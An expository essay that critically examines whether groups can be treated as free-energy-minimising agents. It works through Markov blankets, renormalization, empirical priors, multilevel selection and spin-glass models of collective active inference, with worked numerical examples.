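Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, encountered a collider when directly testing the steady-state condition. He simulated a chemical system whose spots feed on a substance around them, grow, divide and die, so they resemble organisms about as closely as a simple system can. For about 96,000 observations of spots, he measured the average concentration in the core and in a ring just outside. He defined the blanket as the net flow of the two chemicals across the spot's edge.

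| What is held fixed | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow across the edge | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 |

Holding the flow fixed increased the dependence between the inside and the outside by 73%, because flow depends on the difference between the two. Holding the edge concentrations fixed lowered it by only about a fifth. More detailed measurements of the inside and the outside could only have raised the figure for the flow. A band of the surrounding field about as thick as a spot's radius worked better as a boundary, separating the inside from everything beyond the band. Pearson points out that any short-range field would behave this way, whether or not it contained an organism.

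The test also gives some reason to treat blankets as a matter of degree. On a linear measure, the flow removed about 38–40% of the variance that inside and outside share, and the counter in the bakery removes 59%. Neither is close to 100%, but a leaky blanket may be good enough for some purposes. Once the number of orders is known, also learning the state of the oven would reduce the remaining uncertainty about demand by less than 5%. How much leakage to tolerate would depend on how inaccurate ignoring it makes the group-level predictions.

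### A crowd, a firm and two overlapping groups

The people in a station hall at rush hour change every few minutes, but the crowd keeps roughly the same shape. De Vries's conditions assume a fixed list of members, so they don't apply to the crowd as they stand. In 2013 Friston denied that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern among its molecules almost at once, and a crowd has a milder form of the same problem. Beck and Ramstead avoid this problem by attaching the blanket to roles instead of particular elements. Their algorithm labels each element at each moment as interior, boundary or surroundings, and lets the labels change. It correctly labeled the parts of a burning fuse and of a simulated cell. In the station, a commuter could be part of the boundary at 8:10, part of the interior at 8:12 and gone by 8:15. But a crowd defined this way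 can persist while every person in it is trying to get out. An organ can't outlast the blankets of all its cells unless new cells replace them, so its persistence is at least some evidence of how its cells are doing.

Employees who deal directly with outsiders need not be a problem, because those dealings, like a bakery clerk's daily work with customers, are part of the firm's blanket. The difficult cases are channels that both sides can write to, such as a group chat with staff and suppliers, and quantities that both sides influence, such as a haggled price. A modeler can usually handle these by describing the exchange in more detail. Each fix is reasonable, but if the modeler keeps redrawing the boundary until the independence holds, Raja and colleagues' worry becomes hard to dismiss. Actions also count as part of the blanket whether they are taken on the firm's behalf or at its expense.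 If the clerk regularly gives free bread to friends, this is one of the bakery's outward-facing actions, and it becomes fairly unsurprising after a few months.

In the nested picture, each member belongs to exactly one group at the next level up, so overlapping groups do not fit it. The bakery clerk, for example, also belongs to a family. One can still draw a blanket around each group separately, treating the clerk's dinners at home as contact with the world outside the bakery and the clerk's work as contact with the world outside the family. Building on a proposal by Kiverstein and colleagues, *A Matter of Time* (2026) replaces an organism's single blanket with many partially overlapping ones, each tied to a particular process and period. This idea extends fairly naturally to groups.

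It does not help with conflicts between the groups, however. Suppose the bakery would do best if the clerk stayed until ten, the family wants the clerk home by six, and the clerk regularly gets home at eight. The steady states of both groups come from the same events, so eight o'clock is the least surprising time for both. As with the two defectors, the conflict appears only if a modeler gives each group preferences separate from its habits.

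## Coarse-graining from members to group

De Vries's argument leaves open how to find the slow variables that describe a group. Physicists find such variables using renormalization, a method Friston has adapted to systems with Markov blankets.

### Renormalization in a row of magnets

Renormalizing a system means replacing a detailed description of it with a coarser one, working out which equations govern the coarser one, and repeating. For example, suppose each magnet in a long row points up or down, points the same way as its neighbor 95% of the time, and depends on the rest of the row only through its neighbors. If every second magnet is ignored, two neighbors in the remaining row point the same way when both matched the ignored magnet between them or both opposed it, which has a probability of 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. The remaining row follows the same kind of rule as the original, with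 90.5% in place of 95%. A second round lowers the probability to 82.8%, and a third lowers it to 71.5%.

*Parcels and particles* (Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2020) gives a working definition with three parts: a set of random variables, a coarse-graining operation, and the requirement that this operation preserve the form of the system's Lagrangian, the function from which its equations of motion follow. In the row of magnets, the variables are the magnets' directions, the operation drops every second magnet, and the preserved form is a chain of influences between neighbors.

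Coarse-graining can reverse the rule relating neighbors while keeping the form of the equation. Suppose each magnet points the *opposite* way from its neighbor 95% of the time. Dropping every second magnet again leaves a row whose neighbors agree 90.5% of the time, because two reversals cancel.

### The slow-mode argument

*A free energy principle for a particular physics* starts from a set of interacting units whose states change according to

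dx_n/dt = f_n + Σ_m λ_nm x_m + ω_n.

Here f_n is a baseline motion, λ_nm is the strength with which unit m influences unit n, and ω_n is random noise. The aim is to show that larger units made of these obey an equation of the same form.

The procedure begins by sorting the states into "particles", each with internal states and a blanket. It picks the state with the densest connections, makes it internal (perhaps with a few close neighbors), and identifies its blanket from the pattern of influences. It then sets this particle aside and repeats the process with the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle.

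The next step removes the internal states. Particles influence one another only through their blankets, so each internal state can be replaced by its average value for a given blanket state. Deviations from that average affect only the particle's own blanket and are treated as noise.

The remaining blanket states still contain both fast and slow motion. Friston separates the two using modes, which are combinations of states that each die away at their own rate after a disturbance. If two rooms share a door, for example, the difference between their temperatures may vanish in minutes, while their average takes hours to return to normal. The procedure keeps the slow modes and treats the fast ones as additional noise. The slow modes serve as the states of the units one level up. They obey an equation with a baseline motion, mutual influences and noise, so the procedure can start again.

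Each level is slower than the one below because the procedure discards whatever is fast, so finding this slowing in a particular system is not evidence for the theory. The form preserved across levels is very general. Friston obtains it by expanding the motion around the current state and writing out the linear terms, and almost any smooth system can be approximated this way near a given point. The baseline motion, the strengths of influence and the noise can all differ between levels.

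The procedure turned the primordial soup's 896 states into 128 particles, then into 18 larger ones, which Friston compares to cells, and finally into two. Only five of the 18 had internal states, and only one of the final two did, so most of the "cells" had nothing that could count as a belief. The recursion preserves the equation, but the particles it produces may lack some parts of an agent.

In *Parcels and particles*, Friston and colleagues applied the method to brain scans of one person. They grouped 1,024 small patches of brain into 57 particles, then five, then one. Typical time constants (how long a disturbance takes to fade) rose from about one second to about ten. From one level to the next, size grew by a factor of 2.13 and time constants by 2.37. Some of the larger particles had modes that would grow forever, which is impossible. Friston and colleagues attribute this to their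 linear approximation.

They also extended the trend to scales larger than the brain. It gives about six minutes for something 76 centimeters across (a visit to the doctor), three hours for 15.5 meters (a dinner party for six) and four days for 310 meters (a scientific conference). These matches come from extrapolating a line fitted to one brain and then looking for social events of about the right size and length, so they don't show that the guests at the party compose a larger particle.

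### Two thermostats and an open door

Suppose two rooms each have a unit that can heat and cool. The left unit is set to 19 °C and the right one to 21 °C. If we measure temperatures as deviations from 20 °C, the set points are −1 and +1. Each unit pulls its room toward its set point with a strength of 1 per hour, and heat flows through the door between the rooms with a strength k:

dx₁/dt = −(x₁ + 1) + k(x₂ − x₁)

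dx₂/dt = −(x₂ − 1) + k(x₁ − x₂)

Noise can be left out for now. To apply the slow-mode argument, treat the two temperatures as the blanket states of one larger particle, the building. Adding the equations and halving the result gives the motion of the average temperature m, and subtracting the first from the second gives the motion of the difference d = x₂ − x₁:

dm/dt = −m

dd/dt = 2 − (1 + 2k)d

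The average returns to 0 at rate 1, whatever k is. The difference settles to 2/(1 + 2k) at rate 1 + 2k. With the door wide open (k = 10), the time constant is an hour for the average and about three minutes for the difference. The procedure would therefore keep the average and discard the difference. The building then obeys the same kind of equation as a single room with its own thermostat, and an engineer who recorded only the average could reasonably conclude that the building has one thermostat, set to 20 °C.

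The temperature difference between the rooms settles at 2/21 °C, or about 0.10 °C. The left room stays at 19.95 °C and the right one at 20.05 °C, each 0.95 degrees from its set point. The left unit cools all day while the right one heats, and the heat flows through the door from the right room to the left.

If each unit's preferences form a bell curve with a variance of 1, being a distance x from its set point adds x²/2 nats to its surprise. The building's excess surprise, measured the same way from its set point of 0, is zero in every row of the table.

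| Door strength k | Rate at which the difference settles | Remaining difference | Each room's distance from its set point | Each room's excess surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Opening the door from k = 0 to k = 10 raises the members' total surprise by 0.91 nats but does not change the group's. The single-thermostat description also becomes more accurate as k grows, because the difference between the members shrinks and changes faster, so the building looks most like one agent when its members are furthest from what they prefer.

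Members can still disagree when the coupling comes from their own preferences rather than from a physical constraint like the door. Suppose two friends are choosing seats in a cinema. One likes the front, the other likes the back, and k measures how much each dislikes sitting apart. The coupling adds kd²/2 to each friend's surprise. At k = 10 they sit almost together in the middle, at an excess of 0.50 nats each. They compromise because they want to sit together, but they still disagree about where, since the friend who likes the front would have zero excess if the other gave in completely.

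### Timescales, groupings and lost information

At k = 10, the rooms exchange heat much faster than either unit heats or cools them. This can still meet the condition in de Vries that each member's inference be faster than the coupling between members, because a thermostat can infer quickly and act slowly. If each unit has a sensor that catches up with the room temperature within seconds, the condition holds and the rooms settle at the same temperatures.

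We could also require the members' actions to be faster than the coupling. That would restrict us to the top of the table, where the conflict is mild. At k = 0.1, each room is within 0.17 degrees of its set point. But the average and the difference then settle at nearly the same rate, 1 and 1.2, so there is no good reason to keep one and discard the other. In this example, at least, the conflict is mild only where the building no longer has a single slow variable.

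A separate problem is that a system can be divided into particles in many ways. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston acknowledges that his procedure is one of them. He also chose the number of internal states per particle by hand (one, four and one at the three levels of the soup). Friston and colleagues began *Parcels and particles* as a practical tool for analyzing brain scans, but gave up that aim because the theory, including the question of whether the partition is unique, "proved too involved".

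The choice of grouping can determine whether a conflict is visible. For example, suppose two of four rooms are set to 19 °C and the other two to 21 °C. If open doors connect rooms with different settings, grouping connected rooms produces two suites that both have a set point of 20 °C, with no conflict between them. If the doors connect rooms with the same setting, it produces one suite at 19 °C and one at 21 °C, and all the conflict is between them. The procedure selects groups and modes based on how strongly each state's motion responds to changes in the others. In a linear system like this one, the set points are constants that don't affect those responses, so they influence neither which rooms are grouped together nor which modes are kept.

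The set points affect the group's baseline motion only in combination. A pair of rooms set to −5 and +5 has the same group equation as a pair both set to 0, so no amount of data on the average could distinguish the two buildings. Yet with k = 10, each room in the first pair is 4.8 degrees from its set point and has an excess surprise of about 11 nats, while both rooms in the second pair are at their set points. The group's set point also need not be midway between the rooms' set points. If the left unit is three times as powerful as the right one and the door is wide open, the building settles near 19.5 °C, closer to the stronger unit's setting.

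Coarse-graining also reduces noise. If the members' random fluctuations are independent and equally large, the variance of their average is inversely proportional to their number. De Vries concludes that large nested agents respond almost deterministically to what they observe, so any remaining uncertainty is about the environment. This requires the fluctuations to be independent, since the effect of a cold front that hits every room at once does not average out. Opposed goals can also cancel, as fluctuations do, so a group can seem sure of its goal even when its members' goals conflict.

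### Renormalising generative models

Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to building models for a single agent. *From pixels to planning* introduces "renormalising generative models", which stack many small POMDPs so that each level summarizes the one below it in space and time. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, reconstructed the method from the published equations and the original code, and translated the code into Python.

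For video, the method cuts each frame into patches and assigns each patch one of a limited number of states. The general routine that Zaghw and colleagues describe then calculates how much each patch's state reveals about every other patch's state over time, and groups the patches that share the most information. Each distinct pattern in a group becomes one state at the group's level. In their example, two on–off sites go through the patterns 00, 01, 01 and 11, which the method labels 1, 2, 2 and 3.

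The labels alone don't determine the next state, since state 2 is followed once by itself and once by state 3. The method therefore makes two tables of successors. The first contains the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 2, and the second contains the step from 2 to 3. A "path" is a label for the table in use. If the level above receives the state and path at every second step, it gets "state 1, path 1" and then "state 2, path 2", from which the full sequence can be recovered. Repeating this combines short movements into events and events into longer episodes. Each group has only one parent at the next level, which keeps the tables small. When the model makes predictions, each higher state supplies the initial states and paths of the groups below it.

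Friston and colleagues first tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built the hierarchy from 13 examples of each digit and refined it on 10,000 training images, of which the model used only about a fifth. It classified 95.1% of new images correctly, and 99.8% of the half to which it assigned the highest probability. That probability is therefore a good indicator of how reliable a classification is, but the overall accuracy is not competitive, since ordinary neural networks passed 99% on the full test set decades ago.

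In a simplified version of the video game Pong, the agent learned from 1,024 frames, selected from 21,280 frames of random play because they led from one successful hit to the next without a miss. Learning took about 18 seconds on a personal computer and compressed the frames into 233 events. The agent then played by predicting a path to the next hit and moving the paddle to make the prediction come true, and it didn't miss the ball in the 512 frames shown. Much of this success came from how the frames were selected, because a model that has seen only successful play can predict only successful play. In a simplified Breakout, where the ball has to knock out rows of targets, the agent learned from 2,048 frames and missed occasionally. The same method reproduced short videos, birdsong and jazz piano.

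Friston and colleagues did not benchmark their method against others, and they call such models "necessarily brittle" because they cannot respond to events unlike those they have encountered. Zaghw and colleagues' reconstruction passed all its checks against the original code on three demonstrations. They note that this confirms the translation but does not validate the framework, and they leave a formal treatment of its link to renormalization for later work. They also found places where the code simplifies the equations. For instance, the equations allow a level to pass its uncertainty upward, but the routine that builds the hierarchy passes only a definite label, even when a pattern falls between two known ones.

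The Pong results are some evidence that coarse-graining is an efficient way to represent a world with structure at several scales. Even much stronger results would not show that several agents with separate models form a larger agent, because the patches and events in the Pong model are all parts of one agent's model of the game. A patch of the screen has no preferences and takes no actions. The whole hierarchy serves one goal, returning the ball, and no part of it has its own goal that could conflict with that one.

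Two-player Pong would be closer to a test. Suppose we trained the same kind of model on it, again keeping only the play between one hit and the next, and let it control both paddles. It would learn the events that keep the ball in play and would aim for an endless rally, whereas each player it learned from was trying to make the other miss. The model might predict both paddles very accurately while the ball stayed in play and still have a goal that neither player had.

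## How higher levels constrain lower ones through priors

Coarse-graining builds a description of a group from its members. The free-energy literature mostly relies on priors to describe influence from the group to its members, where a belief or preference at the group's level becomes the starting point for each member's inference. The mathematics is clear, but it is less clear whether anything actually passes from a group to its members, which depends on who holds the group's belief and how members learn of it.

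### Empirical priors

Suppose the owner of 20 bakeries forecasts how much sales will grow this year, and each shop's manager combines the forecast with the shop's own figures. A two-level model contains the chain's growth rate g, each shop's growth rate s_i, and the figures o_i that its manager sees:

p(g, s, o) = p(g) × ∏ p(s_i | g) p(o_i | s_i).

The factor p(s_i | g) is an empirical prior. *Priors and prejudice* uses this term for priors at the intermediate levels of a model, which are updated by evidence from lower levels. Here, each shop's prior depends on g, and the figures from all the shops help determine g. In the Gaussian models of *Hierarchical Models in the Brain*, the data enter at the lowest level and fixed priors at the highest. The levels in between exchange prediction errors, which are the differences between one level's prediction and the estimate at the level below.

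If the owner's belief q(g) and the managers' beliefs q_i(s_i) are separate distributions, the free energy of the whole model is

F = KL[q(g) ‖ p(g)] + Σ F_i, with

F_i = E_q(g) KL[q_i(s_i) ‖ p(s_i | g)] − E_q_i[ln p(o_i | s_i)].

F_i, the member's share, has the usual complexity and accuracy terms, and the group's belief enters only through complexity. A manager who departs from the forecast adds nats to the complexity term, and the departure lowers F_i only if it makes the shop's figures less surprising by more than that amount.

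### A contest of precisions

When all the distributions are Gaussian, the manager's best estimate is an average of the forecast and the figures, weighted by their precisions. If the forecast is 0% with a precision of 4 and the shop's figures indicate 10% with a precision of 1, the estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 5 = 2%. If the forecast's precision is only 0.25, the estimate is 10 / 1.25 = 8%.

| Precision of the forecast | Estimate if the figures show 10% | Free energy if the figures show 10% | Free energy if they show 0% |
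|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 41.0 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 5% | 26.3 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 11.7 | 1.72 |

A precise group prior slightly lowers the free energy of a typical member and greatly raises that of an unusual one. The free energy in the top and bottom rows is equal for a figure about 1.5 percentage points from the forecast.

Revising the prior can also help most members but harm one. Suppose the owner first expects the chain to grow by 0%, also with a precision of 4, and then 19 shops report growth of 10% while one reports 0%. The owner's best estimate rises to 7.6%. With this as the new forecast, the figure from each of the 19 shops becomes about 38 nats less surprising, but the other shop's figure becomes 23 nats more surprising, and its manager now estimates growth of 6.1% even though the shop reported none. Total surprise falls, as it must when all the beliefs belong to one model, so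 the revision produces aggregate coherence without unanimous coherence.

So far the contest has been about facts, and the precisions can be right or wrong. If growth rates vary across shops far more than the forecast's precision implies, the owner should lower that precision. *The phantastic organ* describes the brain doing something similar. Each prediction error's influence relative to the others depends on its predicted precision, which the brain estimates from the size of past squared errors.

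The same arithmetic applies to preferences, but precision has a different meaning there. Suppose the owner wants prices to stay the same and a manager wants to raise them by 10%, again with precisions of 4 and 1. A 2% increase minimizes their summed surprise, leaving the manager's surprise 32 nats above its minimum and the owner's 8 nats above its own. No record of past prices could show that the owner's precision of 4 was too high, because it measures how strongly the owner cares. Using the word "precision" for both beliefs and preferences makes it easy to mistake a more powerful party for a better-informed one.

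### Fitting the group and fitting oneself

The managers have to make sense of the owner's forecast without anyone having to make sense of them. In *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups*, Hoey (2021) models groups in which each member and the rest of the group have to make sense of each other. He treats everyone except agent i as a single second agent, and splits the group's free energy into agent i's free energy and a term for mutual intelligibility. The second term is low when the agent's model explains what the group does and the group's model explains what the agent does.

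To find an equilibrium, Hoey gives the group a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent one with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The intelligibility term then comes to

1/σ² + 2σ + 2σ³/3.

The 1/σ² term falls as σ grows, because a more flexible agent is easier for the group to accommodate. The rest rises, because a less sharply defined agent is harder to find. The sum has its minimum at σ ≈ 0.84, which Hoey calls a "sweet spot". If the 1/σ² term is multiplied by 100 to represent a larger group, the minimum moves to about σ = 2.4. Hoey concludes that fitting into a larger group takes more flexibility.

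The size of this shift is doubtful. The formula leaves out the normalizing constant of the agent's normal curve and the height of the flat distribution that Hoey uses for the agent's behavior, both of which depend on σ. Restoring them and keeping his other assumptions gives 2/(3σ²) + ln σ + σ²/6, plus a constant. The minimum is then at σ = 1, the group's standard deviation, and weighting the first two terms by 100 moves it only to 1.15. The direction of the result is unchanged, but the size of the group has little effect.

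A confident forecast from the owner pulls every manager toward one number, but in Hoey's account the group pushes its members toward broader models, while each individual favors a simple and precise one. He illustrates the trade-off with two boys looking for each other in the dark, each rewarded for how much of the other's light falls on him. They do badly if both use narrow beams, which rarely meet, or wide beams, which are dim. They do well if both use medium beams, or if one uses a narrow beam and the other a wide one, so there can be more than one equilibrium.

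Hoey then extends the model to agents with two levels, one for facts and one for shared social emotions. Such agents have three kinds of uncertainty, one for each level and one for the link between them. He assumes that the same trade-off holds along every direction in the three-dimensional space of these uncertainties, so the sweet spot becomes a "sweet surface", on which more uncertainty of one kind requires less of another. He conjectures that uncertainty corresponds to political freedom and precision to equality.

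Hoey describes the derivation as a first approximation with "numerous assumptions and shortcuts". It assumes, among other things, that the agent and the group no longer learn from each other, generate no data jointly and face no outside forces. The curve also omits the agent's own free energy, so it doesn't show that an agent would choose the sweet spot for its own benefit, and Hoey calls finding it "non-self-interested".

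### Alignment without a message from above

Kaufmann and colleagues object to models in which a higher level determines what lower levels do. In their view, simulations like the 16-cell simulation, where every cell has a built-in prior about its role in the whole, succeed because of instructions from outside. They present their own simulation of two agents on a ring as a case where alignment arises from the agents' interactions, without top-down priors or incentives.

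Neither agent knows where on the ring it is. At each step, each agent receives one bit from a chemical sensor and sees how far away its partner is and how the partner last moved. It then stays put or moves by one cell. The sensor's highest chance of firing is 99% for the strong agent and 5% for the weak one. The shared target is at cell 30, and the private ones are at cells 15 and 45.

"Theory of mind" here means inferring one's own position from the partner's behavior. If the partner stops at what must be one of its targets, and the agent knows how far away the partner is, it can work out where it is itself. A parameter α limits the influence of this evidence by mixing it with a flat distribution:

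αq + (1 − α)/60.

Kaufmann and colleagues set α to 0 for the strong agent in all conditions, and to 0.2 for the weak agent in the conditions with theory of mind. At 0.2, even complete certainty about the partner can multiply the odds of one cell over another by at most 16 in a single step. Setting α is another way of setting a precision, and if it is too high, agents risk following partners who know no more than they do. Simulations with α = 0.5 gave a similar pattern of results.

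"Goal alignment" removes the private targets from both agents' preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues ran each combination of theory of mind and goal alignment 180 times, three times from each starting cell. Theory of mind helped the weak agent and goal alignment helped the group, but only the two abilities together clearly helped both.

In one run with both abilities, the strong agent worked out its position after 25 to 50 steps. The weak agent took about 150, and its belief became more precise just as it became able to interpret its partner's behavior.

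Kaufmann and colleagues treat an entire run as one step of inference by the group and leave the group's actions undefined. The agents have no access to the group's free energy, so nothing at the group level can influence them.

This supports Kaufmann and colleagues' claim for theory of mind, since the weak agent does learn from signals between the agents. But they switched on goal alignment by hand, and they acknowledge that the shared goals were "assigned exogenously". They expect that agents could acquire such goals over a longer period in an extended model where the group also acts on its surroundings. In the current simulation, they edit each member's preferences from outside instead of using a prior about the whole.

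### What a manager agent guarantees

In the bakeries, the higher level is a person with a model of their own. *Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) describes such arrangements using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures combine. Each agent has an interface, a generalized Markov blanket that lists its possible outputs and the inputs it can receive after each one. These inputs may depend on the output. For example, someone who closes their eyes receives different sense data.

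A manager agent connects several lower-level agents and gives the resulting collective an interface to the outside world. It is linked to each subordinate in four ways:

- the manager's action outputs go into the subordinate's transition model, where they affect how the subordinate expects its state to change;
- the observations that the manager generates go into the subordinate's inference and choice of policy;
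- the subordinate's predicted observations go into the manager's transition model;
- the actions that the subordinate selects go into the manager's own inference and choice of policy.

The ordinary hierarchical model is a special case, in which the predictions of one level serve as control inputs to the level below.

Under Smithe's composition rule, parts with matching interfaces always form another agent with a definite interface, which can itself be part of a larger agent. The rule can in principle be applied automatically, to any depth. It guarantees that the interfaces fit, but not that the free energy of the subordinates or of the collective will fall. A manager that sends every shop a wildly wrong forecast composes just as well as one that sends a good forecast. Also, a system with a composite interface may not divide into separate systems with the component interfaces. Smithe hopes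 to express goals as formal conditions that managers could pass down and that one could check in a given context, but the paper announces work in progress and only sketches this part.

### Selection at several levels as Bayesian inference

Evolution provides a hierarchy that no one directs. Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019), in *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, start from a known equivalence between natural selection and Bayes' rule. A type's share of the population in the next generation is its current share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. This is Bayes' rule with current shares as prior probabilities, fitness as likelihood and average fitness as model evidence. They extend the equivalence to individuals inside collectives by using a joint probability, the share of all individuals that are of a given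 type and belong to a given type of collective.

For example, suppose half of a population lives in group A, which is 80% cooperators, and half in group B, which is 20% cooperators. Selfish individuals do better than cooperators within each group, but both types do better in A than in B.

| | Fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in A | 3 | 40% | 48% |
| Selfish individuals in A | 4 | 10% | 16% |
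| Cooperators in B | 1 | 10% | 4% |
| Selfish individuals in B | 2 | 40% | 32% |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups, from 80% to 75% in A and from 20% to 11% in B. In the whole population, however, it rises from 50% to 52%, because A grows from half the population to 64% of it. Selection within groups conflicts with selection between them, yet the whole change is a single correct Bayesian update. Selection can therefore have the form of inference even when the levels conflict.

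The conflict disappears if individuals are "frozen", meaning that their fitness depends only on their collective. In the Bayesian model, this removes the direct link between the environment and the individual's type. If everyone in A had a fitness of 3.2 and everyone in B had a fitness of 1.8, the composition of each group would stay the same and the overall share of cooperators would rise to 58%.

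Czégel and colleagues also interpret the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms, as comparisons between models. In their account, units combine into a higher-level unit if doing so raises their average fitness. Because this criterion uses the average, two cells with a fitness of 2 each would combine even if one ended up with 5 and the other with 1. Something else would have to stop the second cell from leaving or make it unable to reproduce alone.

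A further difficulty arises when fitness depends on who else is present. Selfish individuals in A do well only while there are cooperators to exploit, whereas the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data does not depend on the hypothesis's prior probability. Czégel and colleagues allow fitness to change over time, so each update still has the form of Bayes' rule. But average fitness can then fall from one generation to the next, which could not happen if each type's fitness in each group were fixed. They leave temporary groups to future work and do not model how a collective acquires an identity beyond its composition. Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, propose a broader theory in which the same learning phenomena occur at many levels.

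### Who holds the group's belief

In a population, the prior is the population's composition, which reproduction passes on without any individual having to hold it. In the bakeries, the owner holds the forecast and has to send it to the managers. If agents interact only through their blanket states, as de Vries assumes, the forecast can affect a manager's inference only after the manager senses something that conveys it, such as a memo.

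The formula for F_i leaves out how the forecast reaches the manager, which affects how strongly it constrains the manager's estimate. Suppose the forecast has a precision of 4, or a variance of 0.25, but is passed along through several retellings that add an error with a variance of 3.75. A manager with no other information about g should then give the forecast a variance of 4, or a precision of 0.25. The manager's estimate becomes 8% instead of 2%, even though the owner is as confident as before. A group can therefore lose influence over its members because of a noisy channel as well as a weak prior.

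Some models have no channel from the group to its members. In the 2020 simulation by Ramstead and colleagues, 256 simulated neurons form two bounded ensembles. Each neuron infers its place from signals that fade with distance, using a generative model that is the same for all of them and that Ramstead and colleagues compare to a shared genetic code. They write that when units share a model, the free-energy minimum for each cell coincides with the minimum for the ensemble. The group's prior here consists of the 256 copies of the generative model. If someone changed one copy, the change could affect the other neurons only through that neuron's signals and movements. The copies strongly constrain the neurons, but they existed before the group formed.

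Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, proposes a stricter criterion. Simple feedback becomes downward causation when components adjust their behavior to their own estimates of a property they collectively produce. A driver who leaves the highway after judging that traffic is heavy is responding to an estimate of the traffic as a whole, whereas one who brakes because the car in front brakes is responding only to another driver. On this account, each member holds its own, possibly different, version of the group-level belief. Social norms may work similarly, and Kaufmann and colleagues list them as a further step that they did not simulate.

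*Reconciling emergences* offers a statistical test for downward causation. In its simplest form, the test counts a property of the whole as exerting downward causation if it predicts something about a part's future that no single part predicts. Suppose two people at opposite ends of a hallway set their light switches at random, and the lamp is on when the settings differ. If one of them always chooses the next setting according to whether the lamp is on, the lamp predicts that choice perfectly, while neither switch alone predicts it at all. But the result would be the same if the lamp were broken and that person looked at both switches instead, so the test can detect that a part depends on the whole without identifying what carries the influence.

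Intervening on the channel would be more informative. In the bakeries, one could change the owner's forecast without sending a new memo, or replace the memo without telling the owner. If the managers' estimates follow the memo in both cases, then the managers' belief about the owner's forecast constrains their estimates, and that belief can differ from the actual forecast for as long as nobody checks.

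## When individual inference adds up to Bayesian inference by the group

An owner's forecast and a shared genetic code both exist before the members of a group infer anything. A group could also reach a belief that none of its members started with, by combining their separate inferences. Epistemic coherence requires this, and proofs show that it happens in a few models. None of these proofs covers members with opposed goals, and most depend on exactly how the members pass on their inferences.

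### Agents that sample from a Boltzmann machine

*Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (Heins, Klein and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest exact result. A spin glass is a physical model of many magnets that each point up or down and influence one another with varying strengths. In the paper's version, every magnet is an active inference agent.

Each agent sees whether its neighbors are up (σ_j = +1) or down (σ_j = −1). It assumes that a single hidden state z, also +1 or −1, explains what all of them do. Its generative model is

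p(σ, z) ∝ exp(ζz) × ∏ exp(γσ_j z) / (2 cosh γ),

where ζ is the agent's initial leaning toward up and γ is the precision it gives to a neighbor's action as evidence about z. (This γ is unrelated to the precision of policies.) Bayes' rule then gives

p(z = +1 | σ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γ Σ σ_j))).

The agent samples its action from this belief, so an agent that is 88% sure z is up goes up with 88% probability. Its neighbors then observe its action and do the same.

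Physicists simulate magnets with a very similar rule. They assign an energy to every arrangement of the whole system,

E = −γ Σ σ_i σ_j − ζ Σ σ_i,

where the first sum runs over connected pairs. If γ is positive, the energy is low when neighbors agree. Glauber dynamics, named after the physicist Roy Glauber, updates one magnet at a time and turns it up with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE)). Here ΔE is the system's energy with that magnet down minus its energy with that magnet up. All the terms that don't involve this magnet cancel, which leaves ΔE = 2(ζ + γ Σ σ_j). The agent's rule and the magnet's rule are therefore the same. Glauber dynamics is known to visit each arrangement, in the long run, with a probability proportional to exp(−E), so the agents do too, although none of them represents E.

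For example, take three agents who all see each other, with γ = 0.5 and ζ = 0. If they take turns updating, each arrangement has the long-run weight exp(−E). For simultaneous updates, Heins and colleagues derive a different weight, the product of 2 cosh(γ Σ σ_j) over the agents.

| | Number of arrangements | Weight of each, taking turns | Weight of each, updating at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 2 | 4.48 | 29.39 |
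| One differs from the other two | 6 | 0.61 | 12.34 |
| Share of time in agreement | | 71% | 44% |

Calculating from the agents' individual moves gives the same figures. An agent that sees both others up goes up with probability 0.88, and one that sees a split flips a fair coin. If they take turns in random order, agreement breaks with probability 0.12 at each step. A split ends only if the odd one out gets the turn and joins the others, which has probability 0.88/3, or 0.29. The share of time in agreement is then 0.29/(0.29 + 0.12), or 71%. If all three update at once, agreement breaks with probability 0.31, because any of them may switch, and a split ends with probability 0.25. They then agree 44% of the time. Three agents who ignored each other would agree 25% of the time.

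Holding some of the agents fixed turns sampling into inference. A Boltzmann machine, which is a network of two-state units, works this way. Some units are set to the data, and the rest sample from the posterior distribution given those data. Heins and colleagues let each agent assign a separate precision to each neighbor, and show that the group is then a Boltzmann machine in which the weight of the connection between two agents is twice their precision for each other. For instance, if one of the three agents is always up, each of the others is up 81% of the time, which is the exact posterior probability under the group's model.

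That model describes the members themselves, so the 81% is the probability that one member is up given that another is. If the fixed agent stood for a forecast of heavy rain and another agent for the level of a river, 81% would be a good estimate only if the river rose that often after such forecasts. The precisions would have to be tuned to make the estimate match that frequency, but in this model they are given.

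When all three members are up, each is 88% sure that a hidden state explains this, but no such state exists, and each has observed only the other two. Each member treats its neighbors as independent sources of evidence, even though they copy it and each other. The group's sampling is exact despite this mistake.

### What breaks the equivalence

When the agents update simultaneously, the group still samples, but from a different distribution. Under its own model, an agent has a surprise of 1.19 nats when the other two agree and 1.63 when they don't. The three agents' total surprise averages 3.83 nats when they take turns and 4.06 when they update simultaneously. Their models and preferences are the same in both cases, so the timing alone makes them worse off.

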